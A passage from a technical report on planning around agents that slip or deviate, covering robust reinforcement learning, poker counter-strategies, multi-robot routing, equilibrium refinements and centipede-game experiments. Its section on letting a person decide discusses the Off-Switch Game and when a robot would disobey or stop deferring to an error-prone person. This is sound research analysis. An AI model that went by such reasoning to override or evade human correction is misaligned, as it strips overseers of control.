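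Later work has made such planning more efficient and varied the adversary. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives value equations for the sudden-push case and an algorithm that learns from nearly the fewest trials possible. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary acts at every step but can shift each action only by a limited amount. This limit is also written ε, but here ε is the maximum size of the shift rather than a probability.

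Poker programs face the same problem with an opponent who is trying to win. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built models of seven poker programs from records of their play, typically 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best reply to each model. The reply to one program, PsOpti4, won 137 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it, but lost 129 thousandths per hand on average across all eight opponents in the test. (A player who always folds loses 750.) Best replies did badly even against some weak opponents. One program lost heavily to the best reply computed against it and to a general-purpose strategy, but it beat the best replies to all the other programs.

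Their solution, the *restricted Nash response*, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the planner most. So 1 − p has the same role as ε in the worst-case equation, except that the draw happens once per hand instead of at every move. The planner solves for an equilibrium of this altered game. Johanson and colleagues chose p for each opponent so that the reply could lose at most about 100 units per hand to a perfect adversary. The new reply to PsOpti4 won 85 units against it and 43 on average. A strategy close to the Nash equilibrium, which used no opponent model, won 36 against PsOpti4 and 56 on average.

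The robust reply kept more than half of the winnings against its target and removed the heavy losses against other opponents. It did not beat the equilibrium strategy across the whole field, though some of the other robust replies did, by a few units. Johanson and colleagues also proved that a restricted Nash response wins as much against the model as any strategy with the same worst-case loss. In their tests, lowering p slightly from 1 greatly reduced the worst-case loss but only slightly reduced the winnings against the model.

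The worst-case assumption is too pessimistic for a robot with a loose wheel, because the wheel's slips don't depend on how much harm they would do. The assumption makes more sense when slips happen where they do the most harm, for example if B tends to stall in tight crossings. It is also useful when A has little idea what B does when it departs from its plan, because it covers any behaviour in those steps, provided ε is high enough.

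### How slips add up

A slip rate that looks small for one robot and one step becomes large for a team. If four agents each deviate on 5% of steps (δ = 0.05), the chance that all of them keep to a 20-step plan is

0.95^(4 × 20) = 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017

and the expected number of deviations is four. For the plan to go through unchanged nine times out of ten, each agent would have to deviate on no more than about 0.13% of steps. Any joint plan that works only if everybody follows it exactly is therefore nearly certain to fail, even with fairly reliable agents.

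But many deviations are harmless. For example, a robot that stops in an empty aisle endangers nobody. If the deviations are all delays, a k-robust plan can also tolerate up to k steps of delay per robot. Suppose each of the four robots has a 5% chance of being delayed by one step at each of its 20 steps.

| Delay the plan tolerates (k) | Chance that one robot stays within it | Chance that all four do |
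|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

With three steps of slack, a plan that would almost always fail usually works. However, robots must pass through each shared cell further apart in time, which makes routes longer and may leave no solution on a crowded floor. The calculation also assumes that delays are independent. A network failure that stops all four robots for ten steps would exceed each robot's slack, although robots that all stop together keep their order.

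An operator that runs all the robots can also fix the order in which they pass each crossing and let the times vary. If one robot is late, the others wait. A can't arrange this with B because they belong to different companies, so A has to choose between fixed timing and watching.

### Fixed plans, replanning and safety margins

In the crossing example, B should reach the crossing at step 3 and leave it at step 4. The table compares five rules for A at ε = 0.1. It includes B's waits and backward steps but omits sideways slips, which would lengthen the comparison without changing the conclusion.

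| A's rule | Delay if B is on time | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at step 4 regardless | 0 | 0.062 |
| Enter at step 5 regardless | 1 | 0.075 |
| Enter at step 6 regardless | 2 | 0.009 |
| Enter one step after B reaches the crossing | 0 | 0.02 |
| Enter once B is at least two cells past | 2 | 0 |

A safety margin helps only if it fits the kind of slip it guards against. A fixed delay of one step, for example, makes a collision more likely. It avoids B if B has waited once, but runs into B if B has stepped back once and gone east four times, which can happen in more ways within five moves.

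Watching B works better than either fixed delay. If A looks before it enters, it already knows about every earlier slip, so only B's next move can surprise it. This cuts the risk from 0.062 to 0.02 and doesn't delay A when B is on time. If A also waits until no single move could bring B back, the risk disappears, and A still loses only two steps.

Zhu and Lin tested rules of this kind with up to 50 agents. The opponents were a mixture of agents that head straight for their goals, agents that sometimes move at random, and agents that avoid each other. The results are average path lengths for the agent the planner controlled, with every collision scored as the longest route allowed.

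| Planner | 2 agents | 20 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, ignoring the others | 7.25 | 88 | 182 |
| One joint plan, never revised | 6.85 | 86 | 187 |
| Joint plan, revised after every move | 6.09 | 72 | 163 |
| Search through sampled futures | 5.47 | 56 | 119 |
| Safe moves only | 7.33 | 74 | 112 |
| Safe moves only, going round parked agents | 4.95 | 36 | 75 |
| Unreachable minimum | 4.16 | 11 | 23 |

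To make a joint plan, the planner guesses every other agent's goal, uses a path-finding program to find routes that don't collide, and follows its own route. With 50 agents, a joint plan that the planner never revised did no better than ignoring the other agents. Revising the plan helped, but much less than the simple rule in the last two planners. That rule removes every action that could lead to a collision with another agent on its next move, however unlikely that move is, and takes the remaining action that leaves the shortest path.

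Under the plain version of the rule, if another agent reaches its goal and parks in the only shortest route, the planner waits behind it forever. The improved version treats an agent that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and plans a way round it. This makes it the best of these planners in every column, though Zhu and Lin's more thorough planners did slightly better for two agents.

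The safe rule also worked well when some of the opponents chased the planner's agent, a behaviour that no candidate goal in the planner's model could explain. With 50 agents it scored 79, against 133 for the search and 194 for ignoring the others. The rule needs no estimate of ε, because it treats every possible next move as one that might happen. This caution is practical because the rule looks only one step ahead. A planner that guarded against every possible sequence of ten moves would hardly ever find a route.

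When all 50 agents used the same planner, the results for the two safe rules reversed, with the plain version scoring 77 and the improved one 209. A rule that is a good reply to other agents' habits therefore may not work well when every agent follows it.

### When B's goal is uncertain as well

A usually has to plan before it is certain of B's goal. In the penalty game with ε = 0.1, suppose A thinks that B plans option 1 with probability q and option 3 otherwise. A's expected payoff from playing option 1 is 6 if B plans option 1 and −93 if B plans option 3, while the safe option yields 0.07 on average in both cases. A should therefore play option 1 only if q is above 0.94. At q = 0.6, a planner that treats B's most likely plan as certain would play option 1 and lose 33.6 on average. Without slips, q would still have to exceed 0.91, so uncertainty about B's goal matters much more here than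 uncertainty about its moves.

Zhu and Lin organise the ways to plan under such a belief by what the planner assumes about its own future knowledge.

- *The belief changes during the plan.* The planner treats its belief as part of the state and works out how each possible observation would change it. This is exact, but feasible only for tiny problems.
- *The belief stays fixed during the plan.* The planner mixes the policies for all candidate goals according to its present belief, solves the resulting single-agent problem, and does so again after the next observation. In effect, it predicts that B will draw a new goal at every step.
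- *The uncertainty ends after the next move.* The planner solves a separate problem for every goal and averages the values of its own next actions. With several opponents, it has to solve one problem for every combination of their goals.

In a demonstration with two agents on a 3 × 3 grid, the exact planner reached its goal in 5 steps. Averaging over separately solved problems took 6 steps, and planning with a fixed belief took 7. The exact planner does better because it accounts for what it can learn from B's moves. If two of its own moves are otherwise equally good, it can choose the one after which B's next step will reveal more. Neither approximation takes this into account.

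In their main tests, Zhu and Lin set ε very low, from 0.0007 on the 8 × 8 map to 0.00002 on the largest map. Such values keep an odd move from ruling out a goal, but they leave almost no margin in the plan for further slips, so most of the caution in these plans must come from uncertainty about where the others are going. They also let one odd move shift the odds between goals by a factor of thousands, so the planner needs to see many ordinary moves, or at least one more telling step, to recover from it.

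*Bayesian Delegation*, from Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Too Many cooks* (2021), applies goal inference to teamwork. Several cooks in a grid-world kitchen have to prepare a dish as fast as they can without communicating. At each step, every cook does the following:

1. It lists the possible allocations of sub-tasks to cooks. Two cooks and two sub-tasks give four, including the two in which both cooks work on the same thing.
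2. It gives more initial weight to allocations that the team could finish sooner.
3. It updates these weights from everybody's moves, including its own, with softmax noise and β = 1.3.
4. It takes the most likely allocation, predicts the others' moves from it, and plans its own best action.

The last step uses the reduction from the beginning of this section, with the other cooks' predicted policies built into the environment. The noise level is fairly high. In this kitchen, a step towards one station and away from another is about 17 times as likely if the cook is doing the first station's sub-task as if it is doing the second's, the same ratio as in a slip model with ε ≈ 0.23. According to Wang and colleagues, cooks using the method finished all the test kitchens faster than cooks using the alternatives, and also worked better with partners that used a different method.

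Committing to the most likely allocation is reasonable in a kitchen, though it would be reckless in the penalty game. A wrong guess in the kitchen usually means only that two cooks reach for the same tomato, and the next few moves correct it. Considering every allocation when choosing each action would take more computation for little benefit.

A wrong guess can do much more harm on the road. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses *inverse games*, the problem of inferring what players want from how they play. In its simulations, a robot car met another car that was equally likely to go straight or turn left across the robot's path. In the most dangerous trials, the other car turned left and reached the intersection first. The researchers counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the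 robot knew the other car's goal.

| What the robot planned on | Collisions when the other car arrived first | Collisions when the robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution over goals | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The single most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The goal that best fits the observed path | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A goal drawn at random from the prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The *maximum-likelihood* estimate is the goal that best fits the path, ignoring how common each goal is. Before the other car starts to turn, many goals fit its path almost equally well, so the estimate is close to arbitrary. The robot would often conclude that the car was going straight and commit to crossing, which is why using the estimate was hardly safer than not watching the car at all.

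Most of the improvement came from using a prior, which reduced collisions from 17% to under 1% even when the robot then planned for a single goal. Planning for the whole distribution eliminated the remaining collisions. It made the robot a little slower when the other car went straight, where planning for the most probable goal was most efficient. The other car in these simulations did not slip, so the results only cover uncertainty about goals. There were also only two kinds of goal, which made the distribution unusually easy to plan with.

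### Letting a person decide

Sometimes the other agent's move is a decision about what the machine should do. Suppose A finds an unlabelled pallet in an aisle. It could move the pallet, leave it, or ask a supervisor who knows what it is. Let P be the expected gain from moving it, which is the sum of all the possible gains weighted by their probabilities, and let N be the expected loss, calculated in the same way. Moving the pallet is worth P − N and leaving it is worth 0. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth

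(1 − e) · P − e · N

because the supervisor approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Asking beats moving the pallet if e < N/(P + N), and it beats leaving it if e < P/(P + N). So A should ask if

e < min(P, N) / (P + N)

This is the threshold D/(D + U) again, with the supervisor as the partner who may slip. With only two possible answers, e = ε/2.

| What A believes about moving the pallet | P | N | Best without asking | Ask if e is below |
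|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of gaining 10, 30% of losing 20 | 7 | 6 | move it | 0.46 |
| 95% chance of gaining 10, 5% of losing 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | move it | 0.05 |
| 95% chance of gaining 10, 5% of losing 1,000 | 9.5 | 50 | leave it | 0.16 |

When the gain and the loss nearly balance, even a careless supervisor is worth asking. When A is already fairly sure, the supervisor has to be more reliable than A's own guess. In the last case, a supervisor who errs 20% of the time is not good enough, because the losses from occasional mistaken approvals would outweigh the gains from all the good ones. If asking reduces the payoff by c, the threshold error rate falls to (min(P, N) − c)/(P + N).

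*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses this kind of choice to study whether a machine would let a person turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person never errs, letting them decide is worth min(P, N) more than the better of the other two choices, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It loses that reason if the person's choice doesn't depend on whether the action is good. For example, a person who presses the switch 30% of the time, whatever the robot proposes, gives it no information about the action.

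*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot has less reason to defer to an error-prone person when it is very sure what that person wants, but that a very uncertain robot defers so often that it is of little use. In the formula, either P or N shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and the threshold falls towards zero.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) extends the problem to a series of orders, from which the robot can learn the person's preferences. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a person who errs on 10% of orders has asked for the east shelf five times in the same situation, and now asks for the west shelf. If the two preferences were equally likely at the start, the odds that the person prefers the east shelf are still 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1, so a robot that follows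 the latest order will almost certainly do the wrong thing.

That argument depends on the robot having the right model. The person may have changed their mind or know something that makes today different. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys can be useless or unsafe. They also argue that machines make mistakes, so operators should sometimes reject a machine's refusal.

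The pallet example shows that when A's model is wrong, failing to ask can be much worse than asking needlessly. In the second row of the table, where the supervisor errs 10% of the time, A should not ask if it is right that the possible loss is 10. Moving the pallet is then worth 9.0 and asking is worth 8.5, so A gives up 0.5 by asking. But if the possible loss is really 100, moving the pallet is worth 4.5 and asking is worth 8.05, so A gives up 3.55 by not asking, about seven times as much. A should therefore ask unless it is at least about seven times as likely to be right about the loss as to be wrong by this much.

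## Planning when every agent allows for the others' slips

In the penalty game, once both players allow for slips, A can't take B's plan as given. It has to find a pair of plans in which each is a best reply to the other, slips included. When ε is below 0.246, the players can settle on any of the three options. Above that, they can settle only on the safe option, because neither would risk trying to match the other on option 1 or 3.

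Trembling-hand perfection, by contrast, depends on what happens as ε shrinks towards zero.

### An equilibrium that one slip undermines

Suppose two robots can swap pallets at a hand-over point. Each decides whether to go there or stay in its own aisle, without seeing the other's choice. The swap is worth 1 to each robot and happens only if both go.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | B goes | B stays |
|---|---|---|
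| A goes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A stays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both going is a Nash equilibrium. So is both staying, because a robot that goes alone gains nothing.

Now let each robot slip. With two actions, the deviation rate is δ = ε/2. If B plans to stay, A's expected payoff is

- (1 − δ) · δ if A plans to go
- δ · δ if A plans to stay.

At ε = 0.1 these payoffs are 0.0475 and 0.0025, and at ε = 0.01 they are about 0.005 and 0.000025. Both tend to zero as ε does, so A is indifferent at ε = 0, but going is better at every ε between 0 and 1. The same holds for B, so neither robot would keep to a plan to stay. If B plans to go, A's payoffs from going and staying are (1 − δ)² and (1 − δ) · δ, which tend to 1 and 0, so neither robot has a reason to abandon a plan to go.

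Selten's *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* generalises this test. It uses altered games in which agents must play every action with at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one way of shrinking these minimum probabilities to zero, equilibria of the altered games approach it.

An equilibrium can pass the test and still be worse for every player than one that fails. Suppose two robots, A and B, can each share a charger or claim it. If both share, each gets 2. If one claims and the other shares, the claimer gets 2 and the sharer gets 0. If both claim, each gets 1. Sharing by both is an equilibrium, since neither robot gains by claiming instead. But if B plans to share and claims by mistake with probability δ, A gets 2 − δ on average from claiming and only 2 − 2δ from sharing. The only equilibrium that survives is the one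 in which both claim the charger and each gets 1 instead of 2.

### When costly slips are rarer

Uniform slips can also keep a bad equilibrium in place. An example is the earlier hand-over game with a third option added, stopping in the aisle between the robots, which blocks all traffic. Both robots receive the same payoff.

| | B goes | B stays | B blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes | 1 | 0 | −9 |
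| A stays | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| A blocks | −9 | −7 | −8 |

Blocking is worse than staying whatever the other robot does, so no sensible robot plans it. But having the option to block still changes the result. Suppose B plans to stay and slips uniformly with ε = 0.1, so that it goes with probability 0.033 and blocks with the same probability. Going is worth −0.267 to A and staying is worth −0.233, so A should stay. This remains true as ε shrinks, so the outcome where both stay is now trembling-hand perfect.

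Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* rules out the equilibrium in which both robots stay by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. A player may take a worse action at most r times as often as a better one, where r is a small number that shrinks to zero. If B plans to stay, it loses almost nothing by going by mistake and about 7 by blocking. With r = 0.1, B might go with probability 0.1 and block with probability 0.01. Going is then worth 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 to A, and staying is worth −0.07, so A should go. Only the equilibrium in which both robots go is proper.

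Unlike softmax noise, Myerson's condition uses only the ranking of the mistakes, not how much each one lowers the agent's payoff. A mistake that costs a cent more than another has to become vanishingly rare compared with the other, which is hard to believe of a person or a robot.

### Slips at each decision

In a game with several moves, a slip can affect a single decision or the player's whole plan. In Selten's *extensive-form perfect equilibrium*, players can slip independently at every decision, and they allow for their own later slips as well as everyone else's. In Eric van Damme's *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, players allow for the others' slips but assume that they will not slip again themselves.

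For instance, robot A can fetch a part, which takes two delicate moves, or leave the job to robot B, which needs only one. The part is worth 1, and each robot gets a delicate move wrong with probability δ = 0.05.

| What A allows for | A fetches the part | B fetches the part | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's slips | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.95 | leave it to B |
| Only B's slips | 1 | 0.95 | fetch it |

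The choices stay the same however small δ becomes. The learning algorithms Sarsa and Q-learning differed in a similar way at the cliff, since only Sarsa allowed for its own slips.

The game theorist Jean-François Mertens preferred quasi-perfect equilibrium because extensive-form perfection can select an *inadmissible* plan, one that is never better than some other plan and is sometimes worse. Leaving the job to B is such a plan, because fetching the part without a mistake is at least as good whatever B does. But that comparison assumes A can carry out its plan. If A's wheels do slip, leaving the job to B gets the part delivered more often.

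A slip can instead affect a player's whole plan, so that a player who slips draws a complete set of instructions for the game. This gives *normal-form perfect equilibrium*. According to *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021), every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also perfect in this sense. The difference between slipping once per decision and once per plan matters most after a player has made an unexpected move.

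### Ten accidents in a row

In the *centipede game*, two players, Red and Blue, take turns choosing whether to take the larger of two pots of money or pass. Taking ends the game and leaves the other player the smaller pot. Passing doubles both pots. In a four-turn version, the pots start at $0.40 and $0.10. If both players always pass, Red gets $6.40 and Blue gets $1.60.

On the last turn, Blue does better to take $3.20 than to pass and get $1.60. Red foresees this and takes $1.60 on turn 3 rather than be left with $0.80 on turn 4. The same reasoning leads Blue to take $0.80 on turn 2 and Red to take $0.40 on turn 1. Both players would be better off if they passed a few times.

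Suppose Red passes on turn 1 anyway. If slips are independent at each decision, Blue should treat the pass as an accident and expect Red to take next time. In a long version of the game, Blue would have to keep expecting Red to take even after Red had passed ten times. According to El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey (1991), in *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games*, several game theorists objected in the 1980s that a pass carries information about how rational a player is, and so about what the player will do later.

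Blue's best move depends on whether Red's slips are independent. On turn 2, Blue can take $0.80 or pass. If Red then passes again with probability p, passing is worth $0.40 + $2.80p to Blue, which is more than $0.80 if p is above 1/7. With independent slips, p is ε/2, so Blue should take unless ε is above roughly 0.29. Suppose instead that a single slip replaced Red's whole plan, which was to take at once, with a random one. Half the random plans that pass on turn 1 also pass on turn 3, so p is 0.5 and Blue should pass, however rare such slips are.

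An observer can also compare accidents with a lasting cause as explanations for repeated passes. Suppose ε = 0.1, so that an accidental pass has probability 0.05, and one player in a million always passes. After four passes, accidents are still more likely. After five, the odds are about 3 to 1 that the player is the unusual type, and after ten they are about 10 million to 1. This conclusion is impossible in a model with only independent slips, because the unusual type has probability zero there.

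### Deviations as signs of an unusual type

The rival reading comes from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a, which is more than 1, and the other gets b, which is less than 0. If the players know which round is last, ordinary reasoning backwards from that round leads both to defect in every round.

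Kreps and colleagues change one thing. Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can only play *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This is enough to make an ordinary Row cooperate:

1. If Row departs from tit-for-tat, Column knows that Row is an ordinary player. Both then defect until the end, so Row gains at most a once and nothing afterwards.
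2. If Row keeps copying, Column still thinks that Row might be the tit-for-tat player. With n rounds left, Column can secure at least qn + b after a round in which it cooperated, by cooperating until Row defects. Row's total stays within a fixed distance of Column's.
3. With enough rounds left, this is worth more to Row than a. The exact condition is n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, an ordinary Row imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 72 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on q but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another is better for both of them, they cooperate for at least the first 927 of 1,000 rounds. These limits are loose, so cooperation would probably last longer.

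Even if Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, Row keeps acting like one as long as Row is unsure whether Column knows. Column then pretends to believe the act because both of them benefit.

A planner such as A needs a forecast of what people do after ten strange moves. Selten's vanishing mistakes don't provide one, though defenders of independent slips can fairly reply that they were never meant to.

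A more damaging reply is that the conclusion depends on which unusual types the modeller allows, as Kreps and colleagues themselves show. If one player might enjoy mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that the other does not, both still defect in every round. If either player might enjoy it, both cooperation and constant defection are possible. A modeller who chooses the types after seeing the data can therefore explain many kinds of behaviour, whereas assuming independent slips at least rules some out.

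The experimental results are mixed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. Cooper and colleagues found that people also cooperated in games they played only once, where a reputation has no value. Altruism can explain that cooperation, but neither altruism nor reputation explained all their results. An odd move may also show how far ahead a player thinks. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, model players who revise their beliefs about each other's sophistication as the game goes on.

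### What people did in the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had students play for real money. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the design. The 138 players came from Caltech and Pasadena City College and played over a computer network. Each stayed Red or Blue throughout a session and met every player of the other colour exactly once, so nobody could build a reputation with an opponent. Some sessions used six turns or higher stakes.

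Only one of the 138 players took the money at every opportunity. The table shows how often players took it in 281 four-turn games, along with three models that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted later. The figures come from their 2015 erratum to *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*.

| Turn | Taker gets | Players who took | Equilibrium plus uniform slips | Softmax | Softmax with 4% altruists |
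|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Red) | $0.40 | 7% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 2 (Blue) | $0.80 | 38% | 50% | 32% | 31% |
| 3 (Red) | $1.60 | 64% | 50% | 68% | 78% |
| 4 (Blue) | $3.20 | 75% | 50% | 94% | 94% |

In the six-turn games, the rates by turn were 1%, 6%, 21%, 53%, 73% and 85%. (The erratum prints 53% for the fifth turn too, but its own counts give 73%.) Higher stakes made people more cautious. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, the first player took on the first turn in 15% of the high-stakes games. Cox and James (2015) repeated the study and found that players stopped somewhat earlier (*On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*).

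The column for uniform slips shows the simple model used in the rest of this subject, with players planning to take on every turn. The model fails completely because players took on only about 35% of their turns, while a player who plans to take and slips at random would take on at least half. The best-fitting ε is therefore 1, so the model predicts that players choose at random on every turn, with even odds of taking.

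In 1992, McKelvey and Palfrey combined random errors, such as pressing the wrong key, with a small share of altruists who always pass. Altruists have a much larger effect than slips. Blue should pass on turn 2 only if Red is likely enough to pass on turn 3, when Red faces the same choice. Red will pass then only if the chance that Blue is an altruist is at least 1/7. In equilibrium, selfish Blues pass on turn 2 just often enough to bring that chance down to 1/7. If the share of altruists is q, Blue then passes on turn 2 with total probability 7q. Red gains by passing on turn 1 if 7q is above 1/7, so q has to be above only 1/49, or about 2%. Independent slips don't change anyone's plan until ε reaches about 0.29.

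In this equilibrium, with 5% altruists and no errors, nobody takes on turn 1, 65% take on turn 2, and 86% take on turns 3 and 4. Players in the laboratory also took more often later in the game, but they waited longer before taking. Cooper and colleagues report that McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the share of altruists at about 5%.

El-Gamal and colleagues estimated both quantities in a three-turn version with larger pots, which 76 students played twice each. About 20% of players were altruists, a share that players strongly underestimated. On 15–20% of turns, players became confused and in effect flipped a coin. That percentage is ε, and because a coin flip picks the planned move half the time, the deviation rate was only 7.5–10%. The share of altruists differed fourfold between the two studies, which is a reason not to carry such an estimate from one game to another.

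In a follow-up, *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996), Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey removed altruists' reason to pass by keeping the total payoff constant. The game started with two equal pots, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. Selfish and generous players alike should have stopped at once, but more than half of the games continued past the first turn, according to the Caltech article. The researchers explained this with quantal response, the equilibrium form of softmax noise. A player loses little by passing early, and can even gain if the opponent is also likely to pass.

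This weakened the case for altruists but did not eliminate it. Softmax alone fits the original four-turn data far better than coin flips, but adding 4% altruists makes the data about 5 billion times more probable. Most of the visible improvement is on turn 1, where softmax alone predicts that a quarter of players take. Healy asked players directly how they valued the possible outcomes of a centipede game and found a sizeable share of real altruists. A forecast for games like this one probably needs to include both mistakes that become rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff and a few unusual types of player.

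### Computing equilibria with slips

A program that computes only a Nash equilibrium may play badly after an opponent's mistake. Suppose B, in a card game, can fold at no cost or make a foolish bet. After the bet, A can raise and win 10, or call and win 1. The bet is a mistake whichever reply A plans, so B folds and A's reply doesn't affect the equilibrium payoffs. A program that looks for any equilibrium may therefore choose the call. But if B has to make the foolish bet with probability at least 0.01, planning to raise is worth 0.1 to A and planning to call is worth only 0.01, so A has to plan the raise.

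*Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) models slips by giving every action at every decision the same minimum probability, ξ, and solves the resulting game with a fast iterative method. In its experiments, the method played much better at rarely reached decisions and was about as fast as methods that ignore slips. Choosing ξ remains difficult because a large value forces both players to make obvious mistakes, while a small one causes rounding problems. At ξ = 0.001, for example, a position that takes six slips to reach has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to register beside ordinary payoffs in standard computer arithmetic.

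Exact methods keep the slip probability as a symbol, ε, instead of choosing a number for it, so the weight of a position becomes a polynomial such as 2ε² or 50ε³. When ε is small enough (here below 0.04), the term with the lower power is larger, so the algorithm can compare the two without setting ε. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) traces this approach from quasi-perfect to extensive-form perfect equilibrium and describes a general polynomial-time method for linear programs that contain such a symbol.

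Linear programs become too big for large games. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) instead solves a series of games with smaller and smaller minimum probabilities. Each game also includes a term that gives it a single equilibrium, so the algorithm can't drift between several. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the policies converge to an exact extensive-form perfect equilibrium. On standard test games, the policies were much more robust to mistakes than those from leading Nash algorithms.

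In poker, a player sees an opponent's odd bet but not the cards behind it. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) therefore allows for slips only in actions that the other player can observe, and assumes that the opponent is otherwise as rational as the odd bet allows. In no-limit poker, this leads to different play from the older definitions. The poker programs that Johanson and colleagues built could win more from a particular weak opponent, but they needed records of its play. These refinements need no such records, and in a zero-sum game they give up nothing against a perfect opponent.

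Allowing for vanishing slips usually makes the computation no harder in principle. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) summarises the general pattern:

- For two-player zero-sum games, polynomial-time algorithms exist.
- For other two-player games, the problem is *PPAD-complete*, which means as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that.
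- With three or more players, the exact probabilities can be irrational, and the problem belongs to a harder class called FIXP.

*The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) showed that with three or more players, approximating a perfect equilibrium is as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium.

The complexity of finding a proper equilibrium took longer to determine, because a player has to rank complete plans by payoff. A player with 100 two-way decisions has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, plans. For games with several moves, the question stayed open for two decades. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) gives an efficient way to compute the best replies needed to find a proper equilibrium, and proves that the problem is hard in a broader class of games.

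Ranking the actions at each decision separately, with all other behaviour held fixed, takes much less work. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows how to compute the resulting equilibrium exactly in polynomial time. In general games, this equilibrium can still include an inadmissible plan, a weakness that Mertens criticised in extensive-form perfection.

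## Telling accidents from intentions in repeated interaction

Slips do more damage when the same agents keep meeting, because each can retaliate for the other's mistakes. Suppose robots A and B share an aisle. On every shift, each robot either clears its pallets (cooperates) or leaves them in the way (defects). Clearing them takes time and mostly helps the other robot. Under the standard payoffs in research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each robot gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

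In the noisy version of the game, each intended move turns into its opposite with a small fixed probability. Most papers call this probability ε or the noise level, but it is a deviation rate, so 10% noise means δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 in this report's notation. Each robot sees the other's actual move but not the intended one.

### Two tit-for-tat players

If both robots play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, and neither slips, each outcome leads to a fixed next one:

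- both cooperated: both cooperate again
- only B defected: only A defects
- only A defected: only B defects
- both defected: both defect again.

A single slip therefore ends mutual cooperation. The robots then take turns defecting, which gives each an average of 2.5 per round. The next slip is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection, and only another slip can end mutual defection.

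The long-run average follows from symmetry. Suppose each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4 in one round. Copying only swaps the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and noise flips cooperation to defection as readily as the reverse, so each outcome still has probability 1/4 in the next round. If δ is above zero, any outcome can follow any other, and the probabilities approach 1/4 from any starting point. The average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

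This average is the same at every noise level between 0 and 1. Less noise only delays the decline. If both robots start by intending to cooperate, the probability that both cooperate in round n is

[(1 + (1 − 2δ)ⁿ) / 2]²

Suppose two tit-for-tat players each have a probability δ of accidentally making the opposite move to the one they intended. At δ = 0.1, the probability that both cooperate falls to 0.31 by round 10. At δ = 0.01, it is still 0.47 in round 50 but falls to 0.26 by round 200. Mahadew and Shock credit Molander with showing in 1985 that even arbitrarily small error rates ruin tit-for-tat.

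### Fixed rules for forgiving

The simplest remedy is to retaliate less. *Tit-for-two-tats* defects only after two defections in a row, so it ignores isolated accidents, but it also never punishes an opponent that deliberately defects every other round.

*Generous tit-for-tat* forgives a defection with some probability g, cooperating in the next round instead of retaliating. If g is too high, the other player can gain by defecting on purpose. Leaving noise aside, a deliberate defection gains the defector 2 points (5 instead of 3), and retaliation in the next round loses it 3 (0 instead of 3). Retaliation has probability 1 − g, so occasional defection raises the defector's score if 3(1 − g) is less than 2, that is, if g is above 1/3.

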